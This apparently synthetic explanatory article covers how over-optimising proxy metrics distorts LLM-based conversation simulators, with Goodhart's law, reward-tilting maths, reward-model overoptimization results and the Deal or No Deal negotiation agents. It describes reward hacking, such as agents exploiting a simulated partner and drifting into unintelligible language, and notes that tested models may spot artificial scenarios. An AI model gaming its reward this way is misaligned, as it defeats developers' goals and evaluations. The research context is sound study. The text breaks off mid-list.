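# Over-optimising proxy metrics in simulated conversation: how a better score can make dialogue less human

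## Simulated conversation and the numbers used to score it

A conversation simulator is a program that writes the lines of a human speaker in a conversation, and sometimes those of both speakers. Nearly all current simulators run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers want simulated talk to resemble real talk, but resemblance is hard to measure directly, so they usually train or select a simulator using a proxy. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want, such as how rarely a speaker's lines contradict one another. Over-optimisation means improving the proxy past the point where further gains make the intended result worse. It is a special case of what economists call Goodhart's law, and in dialogue it can produce simulated speakers that score higher than real people on the proxy while sounding less human.

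In *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the simulator's task as a probability distribution, P(u | C, Ψ), which gives the chance of each possible next line u, given the conversation so far (C) and any available information about the speaker (Ψ). Ψ may be a few facts or a person's whole chat history. If it is empty, the simulator plays an average user.

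Most people who need a simulator instruct an ordinary chatbot to play the user. The alternative is to fine-tune a model (train it further) on logs of real conversations to predict the human's next message instead of the chatbot's. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) finds that instructed chatbots stick to the task but write unusually polished messages, while models fine-tuned on real users sound natural but tend to wander off task.

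### What simulators are for

One use of simulated conversation is to produce training data. Real multi-turn conversations are expensive to collect at scale, so Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, had GPT-4.1 write the user's side of conversations and trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on the results. They then compared the model's reply to a request at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request with no earlier conversation. The in-conversation reply won 30.1% of the time before the extra training and 42.9% after training on 10,000 synthetic conversations. In that version of the experiment, however, scores on separate tests of instruction following and general knowledge each fell by about five points.

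Simulators also stand in for users when developers train or test an AI system. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays a customer, and the system under test has to help that customer while obeying a company's policies. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent through repeated conversations with a simulated user, so the simulator affects what the agent learns as well as how it scores. Simulation is also used in safety testing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used a toolkit called Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates scenarios and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for misbehaviour. Realism matters in these tests because a model that notices artificial details may work out that it is being tested, and researchers can then learn little from its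 behaviour about how it acts elsewhere.

The third use is in research on people, where social scientists give a language model a set of background characteristics and record its answers to a survey or experiment as if a participant had given them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to validate this practice. In the largest comparison it discusses, covering 156 published studies, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with human participants. This suggests that some of the agreement came from the models' tendency to produce effects whether or not people show them, and that the 81% figure alone overstates how well models can substitute for participants.

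Balog and Zhai (2025) say in their overview of the field, *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, that simulated users should vary, with the occasional outlier, and not just reproduce average behaviour.

### PersonaChat and acted small talk

Much of the work on simulated small talk relies on one dataset, PersonaChat, which Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) presented in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. They paid crowdworkers to write 1,155 personas, each a list of about five short facts ("I am a vegetarian. I like swimming."). They then paired other workers at random, gave each one a persona to play, and asked them to chat naturally and get to know each other. Each message could have at most 15 words, and each worker had to write at least six to eight messages. Software rejected messages that copied the persona. They collected 10,907 dialogues in total.

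In an invented example, one worker's persona works nights at a bakery and has two dogs, and the other's is training as a nurse and plays the banjo. The baker opens with "Hi! Just got home from the bakery, my night shift ends at six." The nurse replies, "Wow. I'm up early revising for my nursing exams. When do you sleep?" The baker says, "Once I've walked my two dogs. What do you do for fun?" The nurse answers, "I play the banjo, badly." The exchange reads pleasantly enough, but each of the four lines contains a persona mention, meaning that it states or clearly implies one of the assigned facts.

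People rarely talk like that outside a task that asks them to. In an early trial, Zhang and colleagues noticed that the workers talked about themselves too much, and adding an instruction to both ask and answer questions seemed to help. *A Stack-Propagation Framework for Low-Resource Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024) attributes the problem to the workers' goal of exhibiting a persona, whereas people on social media are guarded about personal information.

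Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Pre-training Based Personalized Dialogue Generation Model with Persona-sparse Data*, tried to measure how often everyday conversation relates to a speaker's persona. Their script marked about 0.88 million of 5.44 million dialogues from the Chinese social network Weibo, or 16%, as persona-related. This figure is rough and not directly comparable with a rate from PersonaChat, because the script used hand-written rules such as word matching, the profiles covered only gender, location and interests, and the dialogues averaged fewer than three messages. Still, Zheng and colleagues reasonably warn, based on the contrast, that models fine-tuned on chats where people act out a persona tend to learn to display the persona in every reply.

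To compare a simulator with human conversation, researchers compute a metric on a reference corpus of human conversations and treat the result as the human level. With PersonaChat as the reference, that level comes from strangers who were paid to play characters, and Zhang and colleagues expected that different instructions would have changed some of their results. A simulator that matches PersonaChat has therefore matched people playing characters. One that mentions its persona more often than PersonaChat's workers did has exceeded people who already had a reason to mention theirs too often.

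### Entailment between sentences

Natural language inference is the task of labelling a pair of sentences as entailment if the second follows from the first, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if neither holds. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018), Welleck, Weston and colleagues built Dialogue NLI, a dataset of such pairs from PersonaChat, with about 310,000 pairs for training. In one entailment pair, a speaker says that music helps with concentration before chess tournaments, and the second sentence is "i like to play chess." "How are you today?" and "i drink espresso" form a neutral pair. In a contradiction pair, the speaker has a brother and three sisters in one sentence and a brother and four sisters in the other.

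The labels use looser definitions of entailment and contradiction than formal logic does. Annotators reduced each persona fact to a triple such as (I, have pet, dog), and a partly automatic procedure matched lines from the dialogues to these triples. Any two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment. Contradictions came from changing part of a triple, for instance "like" to "dislike" or "short" to "tall". Welleck and colleagues also count two sentences as a contradiction if one persona would be unlikely to say both, so "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor" although a person could be both.

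A program trained on these pairs can label new ones. The best one in the paper agreed with the labels on 92% of a test set that human annotators had checked. Training on dialogue made a large difference. Another program scored 90% after training on Dialogue NLI but only 47% after training on sentence pairs derived from image captions.

Researchers apply these labels to two different kinds of pair, and the numbers are easy to confuse. Comparing a line with a persona fact tests whether the speaker stays in character. "Once I've walked my two dogs" entails "I have two dogs", and a high entailment rate (the share of pairs with that label) means that the speaker keeps bringing up the persona. Comparing a line with the previous turn is meant to test whether the conversation is coherent. Strict entailment suits this second test poorly because a good reply usually adds something. "I play the banjo,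 badly" is a sensible answer to "What do you do for fun?", but it does not follow from the question.

Some researchers deal with this by changing what the labels mean. *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019) counts any appropriate, on-topic reply as entailment, treats random or generic replies ("I don't know") as neutral, and builds its contradictions from jumbled words. Others keep the persona-trained labels and apply them to both kinds of pair, as Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026) do in *Eval4Sim*. However, every pair in the experiments behind Dialogue NLI included a persona fact, and none consisted of two consecutive turns, where "I" refers to a different person when the speaker changes. If one person mentions having a dog and the other answers "I have a dog too", the two sentences share a triple, so a program trained on Dialogue NLI may well label them entailment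 even though they concern different people. A high entailment rate between consecutive turns can therefore reflect echoing as much as coherence.

### Other scores, and ways to raise them

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. For a sentence of m words it is exp(−(1/m) Σ ln p(wᵢ)), where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the i-th word. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

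Word overlap compares a model's reply with the one a human gave. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) defines the usual version, the F1 score, which combines the fraction of the model's words that appear in the human's reply with the fraction of the human's words that appear in the model's. If the human said "I have two dogs", then "I have a cat" scores 0.5 and "No pets, sadly" scores zero, though all three are natural answers to the same question. A related score, hits@1, is the share of cases in which a model picks the real reply from a list that also contains 19 random ones.

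In LLM-as-judge scoring, another language model uses a rubric to rate the transcript, often from 1 to 5. The method is cheap and flexible, but Ni and colleagues caution that the ratings shift with the wording of the prompt and the judge's biases. Gul and colleagues doubt that it suits naturalness in particular, because what makes a message sound human (phrasing, pace, how one remark leads to the next) may be impossible to write out as instructions.

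Any of these numbers can become a target. In reinforcement learning, the simulator generates lines, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring lines more likely. Phan and colleagues write the objective as the expected value of R(c, ρ), where c is the situation and ρ is the simulator's output. Anything the reward function leaves out has no effect on that objective.

A developer can also generate several replies and keep the one with the best score, without changing the simulator's training. Welleck and colleagues did something close to this with ready-made candidates, ranking them by a dialogue model's own score minus a penalty for contradicting the persona. In test cases about what a speaker has, such as pets or family, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%. The share that restated the persona fact rose from 55.2% to 74.6%,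 although the penalty did not reward restating it. Part of that increase is due to the candidate lists, which each held ten contradictory replies and ten agreeing ones, but the result still shows that selecting on one feature of a reply can shift another.

### What "human-like" means

People do not all give the same answer, and the same person may answer differently on another day. A human-like simulator should therefore produce a distribution of replies that resembles a human population's. A score that rewards the single most likely reply can move the simulator away from that distribution.

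Suppose that 30% of the lines in a reference corpus mention a persona and 70% do not. A simulator that never mentions its persona will match a randomly chosen human line on this feature 70% of the time. A simulator that mentions its persona at the human rate will match only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Scoring simulators by agreement with individual replies therefore favours the one that omits a common human behaviour over the one that reproduces its frequency.

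The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, ranks the two the other way round. It measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a simulator's distribution Q and a human distribution P it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)],

with the sum running over all possible outcomes x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A simulator that mentions its persona in 60% of lines has a divergence of 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19 nats.

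| Share of simulated lines with a persona mention | Agreement with a random human line | KL divergence from the human distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.36 nats |
| 30% (the human rate) | 58% | 0 |
| 60% | 46% | 0.19 nats |
| 100% | 30% | 1.20 nats |

The order of the two distributions matters. D(P‖Q) weights each outcome by how often humans produce it. It is about 0.18 nats for the 60% simulator but infinite for one that never mentions its persona, because that simulator assigns zero probability to something people do. Reinforcement learning often uses the same measure to limit how far training moves a model from its starting distribution, which takes the place of P.

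Nobody can write down the probability of every sentence a population might say, so researchers compare distributions over something countable, such as survey answers or entailment labels. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies of simulated participants that do this, using distances such as KL divergence. Many comparisons of dialogue use only an average, which is an even weaker test. If speakers in a human corpus mention their persona in 30% of lines, a simulated corpus can match that rate with three speakers in ten who mention it in every line and seven who never do, and it might not contain a single speaker who talks the way the humans did.

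## Why rewarding a proxy can move a simulator away from people

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about UK monetary policy, that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when policymakers start using it to steer the economy. For example, if a central bank notices that inflation follows some measure of the money supply and starts to steer that measure, banks and borrowers may behave differently, and the link may disappear. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

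Neither wording explains why the measure stops working. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their examples involve wind speeds, school tests and bounties for dead cobras, so the dialogue examples below are invented.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting for a high score favours both quality and lucky errors. Suppose a judge model's ratings of how natural a simulated line sounds are right on average but noisy. A developer who generates 100 lines and keeps the top-rated one will probably get a good line, but not as good as its rating suggests. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the fraction of the apparent gain that is real is, on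 average, Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)], or half when the variances are equal. This is harmless, since a higher rating still means a better line on average.

Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous. It occurs when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In ordinary chats, a speaker who picks up the partner's words is probably listening, so a developer might reward overlap between consecutive turns and get a better simulator for a while. With enough optimisation, the two simulated speakers end up repeating each other. Nobody in the original chats did that, so the developer could not have foreseen it from the correlation in those chats. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

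In the causal variant, the developer raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. People who get on well tend to chat for longer, but a simulator rewarded for long chats can prolong them by never saying goodbye, which doesn't improve rapport.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a company that sells simulated users might learn which judge model a customer will use to choose between suppliers. It could then fill its transcripts with whatever that judge scores highly. The customer's score would then reflect the supplier's effort to win the contract, and would become less useful as the supplier learned more about the judge.

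### Measurement error and overshoot

Another distinction, between measurement error and overshoot, matters at least as much for simulators. Measurement error occurs when the developer does want more of something, such as natural-sounding lines, but the proxy measures it imperfectly. A better judge or more ratings would reduce this error. Overshoot occurs when the metric is accurate but people show only a moderate amount of the feature, so increasing it past the human level makes the simulator less like them.

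Suppose a program counts persona mentions without error. If people mention their persona 1.5 times per chat on average, a simulator that averages three mentions scores twice as high as one that matches people, but it is less like them. Improving the counter would not help, because the mistake is assuming that a higher count is better.

Overshoot is closest to Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant, since the relationship between the metric and the goal changes as optimisation continues. But overshoot does not require strange or extreme conversations. The relationship changes at the average for ordinary human talk, and a simulator can pass that average while each of its chats still looks like something a person might have said.

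Developers of question-answering systems can often ignore this problem because they want answers to be as correct as possible, though length and politeness do cause trouble. A simulator is meant to resemble a population, and people show nearly every feature of conversation to a degree between none and the maximum. For example, they sometimes forget what they said or ignore a question. A simulator can therefore exceed the human level of even a desirable feature, such as consistency.

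Overshoot is easy to miss because the first steps often help. A simulator that never mentions its persona is also unlike people, and rewarding mentions makes it more human-like until it reaches their average. Comparing the simulator before and after a short round of training will show the count and the human-likeness rising together. This can reasonably suggest that the count is safe to maximise, although it keeps rising the same way after the simulator passes the human average.

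### How a reward reshapes a distribution

Suppose a simulator starts with a probability distribution P₀ over possible chats, and each chat x earns a reward r(x). Training on the reward alone would push the simulator towards whichever chats score highest. Many developers therefore subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence between the new distribution Q and the old one:

E_Q[r(x)] − (1/β) D(Q‖P₀).

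The first term is the average reward under Q. β sets the strength of the optimisation, so a large β means a weak penalty. Many papers instead use β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1/β here. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this objective began in optimal control theory, and researchers adopted it for language models in 2019. They have also used it for dialogue agents.

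The distribution that maximises the objective has a simple form:

Q*(x) = P₀(x) exp(β r(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ P₀(x) exp(β r(x)).

Each chat's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of β times its reward. This reweighting is called tilting, and Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why it is the optimum, work out how far any candidate Q lies from Q*. Since ln Q*(x) = ln P₀(x) + β r(x) − ln Z, the definition of the KL divergence gives

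D(Q‖Q*) = D(Q‖P₀) − β E_Q[r(x)] + ln Z,

and rearranging gives

E_Q[r(x)] − (1/β) D(Q‖P₀) = (1/β) [ln Z − D(Q‖Q*)].

The left side is the objective. On the right, Z does not depend on Q, so the objective is largest when D(Q‖Q*) is smallest. Its minimum is zero, which occurs only when Q and Q* are the same distribution. Real training approximates this optimum but may not reach it.

To see what tilting does, suppose each human chat contains zero to four persona mentions, with the invented probabilities in the table below, and a simulator already matches them exactly. A developer now rewards the simulator with one point per mention and sets β to 1.

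| Mentions in a chat | Human probability | exp(mentions) | Product | Probability after tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 2.72 | 0.95 | 0.109 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.211 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 20.09 | 3.01 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.312 |

The products add up to Z, about 8.74, and dividing each one by Z gives the last column. The average rises from 1.5 mentions per chat to about 2.8. The KL divergence from the human distribution is β times the new average minus ln Z, which is 2.815 − 2.168, or about 0.65 nats. The share of chats with no mentions falls from one in five to about one in 44, while the share with four mentions rises from one in 20 to almost one in three.

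A stronger penalty gives a smaller shift. With β at 0.5, the average is 2.2 mentions and the divergence is 0.17 nats. But any positive β still moves the simulator, because the average increases with β at a rate equal to the variance of the count, which is above zero whenever the count varies between chats. The penalty therefore limits the overshoot but cannot prevent it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues more generally that a KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty proxy but does not fix the proxy, and notes that some recent large-scale training has dropped the penalty.

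The result is different if the simulator starts out too reticent. Let its probabilities for zero to four mentions be about 0.54, 0.35, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.002, an average of 0.6. (These numbers are chosen so that tilting can reach the human distribution exactly, which would rarely happen in practice.)

| β | Average mentions | Divergence from the human distribution | Divergence from the starting simulator |
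|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.6 | 0.39 nats | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.13 nats | 0.10 nats |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.51 nats |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.17 nats | 1.35 nats |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.65 nats | 2.47 nats |

Up to β = 1, rewarding the proxy makes the simulator more like people, as the developer hoped, but by β = 2 the simulator is further from people than it was before training. The developer normally sees only the reward and the divergence from the starting simulator, which both rise steadily throughout the table. Someone has to compare the simulator with human chats to notice the turning point.

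Changing the reward so that it peaks near the human average would stop the number of mentions from climbing, but it would not recover the human distribution. The average reward is highest when every chat earns the top score. If chats with one or two mentions earned the most, a simulator trained without a penalty would therefore produce only those, and the 20% of chats in which people never bring up their persona would disappear. The human distribution includes all five counts, so it can be optimal only if all five earn the same reward, and then the reward gives the simulator no guidance.

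### How over-optimisation looks when measured

To learn how far a proxy can be pushed before results get worse, researchers have to check the real goal many times, and asking people each time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. They used this "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels, then optimised replies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

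They tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite. This moves the distribution of replies by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, so picking the best of 1,000 costs about 5.9 nats. The alternative was reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted were

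- best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score improves early on and b how fast the gains erode. On the best-of-n curve, all of the gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. On the reinforcement learning curve it takes about 7.4 times, so the decline is slower.

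Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they then ran the experiment with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain, and they say it probably fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the same number of nats represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

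Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Similarly, in the invented example, a stronger penalty only moves the simulator to an earlier row of the table.

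"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret its curves. Well-behaved noise alone would make the gold score grow more slowly than the proxy score, but would never make the gold score fall. The paper therefore attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary replies that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The paper does not expect the adversarial variant, because the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

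The main limitation is that the gold standard was a model, so the experiment cannot detect where that model's preferences differ from people's. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture and may therefore have shared mistakes. The experiment is good evidence about measurement error, but it provides little evidence about overshoot because it tested replies to instructions, for which a higher gold score always counted as better.

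Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data helped but did not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, K the permitted KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of the gold rewards, and p the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

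σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different replies are independent draws from one normal distribution, and that whoever picks the pairs to compare knows nothing about the rewards. Under these assumptions, M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies only about σ √(2 ln N) above the average, so each further gain requires many times more data.

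Gao and colleagues' curves have a peak, but a developer would have to find it by experiment. In Aouad and colleagues' account, the data determine a sensible optimisation budget. This budget, K, should grow in line with ln(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. Beyond that point their bound becomes flat, which explains why further optimisation is useless but does not by itself predict the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

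Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Plain ln M reached 99.0%, a statistically indistinguishable result, although √(ln M) fit better for the larger proxies when the labels had no noise. This is strong evidence that returns grow very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact square root. The pattern held when they used tilting instead of best-of-n sampling. However, the gold standard was still a model, and they reweighted or selected existing replies rather than training a language model on the reward.

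Whether more data would help a simulator depends on what the data are about. More human judgements of which chats sound real would help a proxy learn that three persona mentions are too many. More training examples for a persona-mention detector would only make the count more accurate, and the simulator in the invented example overshot even though its count was perfect.

### What the theorems prove

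Some of the damage is to features that the proxy omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person cares about and a proxy that covers only some of them. The model assumes that the person always prefers more of every attribute, that each attribute has a minimum, and that all of them draw on a shared limited resource. If optimisation of the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because any resources used for it could have raised the proxy instead.

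One example is a recommendation system with four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), whose squares may add up to at most 100. An equal split gives each attribute 5. If the system maximises only the first two and the others drop to zero, those two reach about 7.1 each. The proxy, which is the sum of the first two, rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total of all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

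An omitted attribute at its minimum is not necessarily disastrous, so their main theorem adds two conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad (a compactness requirement), and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy for long enough pushes the person's utility below any given level, although utility may rise at first. They also show that an optimiser can do better if it holds the omitted attributes constant or if a person keeps updating the proxy.

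Dialogue has limited resources of this kind. PersonaChat messages are short, so words about a speaker's own dogs leave less room for reacting to the partner's exams. But the theorem assumes that more of every attribute is better, which is not true for a simulator. It therefore helps to explain why rewarding persona mentions could crowd out other features of talk, but it does not cover the case where the simulator makes too many persona mentions.

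In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy is safe no matter how it is optimised. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies (rules for choosing what to do) in opposite orders. Suppose a robot can clean three rooms and its owner values all three equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy score and makes the owner worse off. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

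Their central theorem covers sets of policies in which every policy can be changed slightly in any direction, such as the set of all policies that choose at random with adjustable probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Language models have adjustable probabilities, so this result suggests that a simplified reward is unlikely to be safe to maximise.

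With a finite list of policies, however, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward exists as long as the policies do not all lie on a single line, as two policies and their half-and-half mixture would. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition to correct the original theorem. A developer choosing among five finished simulators is in this finite situation, but the theorem does not guarantee that the developer's favourite metric is unhackable.

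These results apply to environments with finitely many states and actions and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action, which excludes resemblance to a human distribution. The definition is also strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never come across that pair. As Skalse and colleagues put it, "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They do worry that if simple behaviours early in training do well on the true reward, developers may come to trust a proxy even though optimising it further will lower the true reward. Overshoot looks the same to developers whose simulator starts below the human level.

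The last group of results concerns the size of the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the distribution of very large errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study the same question under a KL penalty. They model the proxy as true utility plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

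If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, they prove that some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence, yet are no more useful than that model. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t² for t ≥ 1, so the average error is 2. A policy that produces errors above 10,000 in one of every thousand replies raises that average to about 22. The KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats, because a thousandth of the replies contributes little to it.

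Kwa and colleagues also prove a more reassuring result. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true utility of the optimal policy grow without limit. They admit that independence probably fails in practice. When they examined two open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, and deliberately searching for high-scoring nonsense yielded little. Using the best example they found in 1% of replies would have raised average reward by less than 0.03 while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence.

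For heavy-tailed errors, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalises making rare outcomes common. The paper proves that this keeps the inflation of the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Unbounded inflation can arise with a learned reward model whose scores have no ceiling, but not with an entailment rate, which never exceeds 100%, or a count of persona mentions in a chat of fixed length. A simulator can still overshoot on either of these measures.

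## Agents rewarded for good deals and cheerful partners

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimisation drives down whatever the proxy leaves out. Two early experiments with dialogue agents came close to this, using rewards that did not depend on whether the agent sounded human. One rewarded points won in a negotiation, and the other mainly rewarded happy, talkative partners.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

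*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) studied a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Both see the same items, but each has private values for them, which add up to 10 points for the whole set. The players chat, then separately enter the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, or if the players give up after 10 turns, both score zero. Crowdworkers played 5,808 games, reached a deal in 80.1% and scored 6.0 points on average.

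The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict every word of the human negotiations. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. In *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides for a talk on the project, Lewis gives an example in which a partner says they will take everything and the model replies that this sounds good.

They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model, the learner, as it negotiated with a fixed copy that stood in for a human. After each of 4,086 simulated conversations, the training program compared the learner's points with a running average. It made the learner's words more likely after an above-average deal and less likely after a below-average one. The wording affected the reward only through the deal it produced.

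Lewis and colleagues also had the agent plan ahead, using a method they call rollouts. Before each turn, the agent writes 10 candidate messages, simulates five ways the conversation could end after each one, and sends the message with the best average result. This resembles best-of-n sampling, and it works with or without reinforcement learning. In the averages below, failed negotiations count as zero.

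| Agent | Points against the simulated partner | Points against people | Points people won from it | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, with rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score by 1.7 points against the simulated partner, but the score fell slightly against people. The agent that used both methods averaged 8.0 points in the deals it closed with people, compared with 6.2 for the supervised model, but it closed far fewer deals. With the simulated partner, it reached agreement more often than the supervised model, in 94.4% of negotiations compared with 87.9%.

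The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked on a pliable simulated partner, but people often chose to walk away with nothing. Agents that used both methods also frustrated human partners by often opening a message with "Deal" and then making a counter-offer, probably because messages that began this way in the human data usually ended the negotiation. The simulated partner was a proxy for a person, and the agents had learned to exploit its weaknesses.

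### The "secret language"

In some early runs, the researchers updated both agents instead of only one, and the agents stopped writing intelligible English. Lewis's slides show one agent writing "i can i i everything else" followed by a row of full stops, while the other repeats "to me" over and over. When both agents are learning, any string of words that leads the partner to accept a good split earns the reward, even if it makes no sense to an English speaker.

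Lewis and colleagues made two changes to prevent this. They kept the partner fixed, so the learner always negotiated with a model trained on human English. They also added a supervised update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement learning updates. The agent's perplexity on human messages then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and some of that increase may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. The paper does not test the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much each one helped. It also mentions the original breakdown only in passing, without measuring it.

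Facebook, where most of the team worked, described the problem openly when it announced the research in June 2017. By the end of July, news outlets were reporting that it had shut down its chatbots in alarm because they had invented a language. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked this coverage, which included an Australian broadcaster's talk of an "artificial intelligence emergency". Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the runs that had drifted and changed the training.

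The agents did drift from English, and Lewis accepted that they had, in some sense, a simple language of their own. His colleague Dhruv Batra said this happened because there was "no reward to sticking to English language".

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes another way to change an agent's strategy through reinforcement learning without damaging its English. One component chooses a move, such as proposing a price of $50, and another finds suitable wording. In tests with people, this system completed more negotiations and behaved more like a human negotiator than earlier systems did.

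### Chatbots rewarded for pleasing people

Small talk has no points to win, so Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, built a reward from signs that a conversation was going well. They put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 14,232 pairs of human messages and chatbot replies, and trained new chatbots on this fixed record. The reward had seven parts with roughly equal weights:

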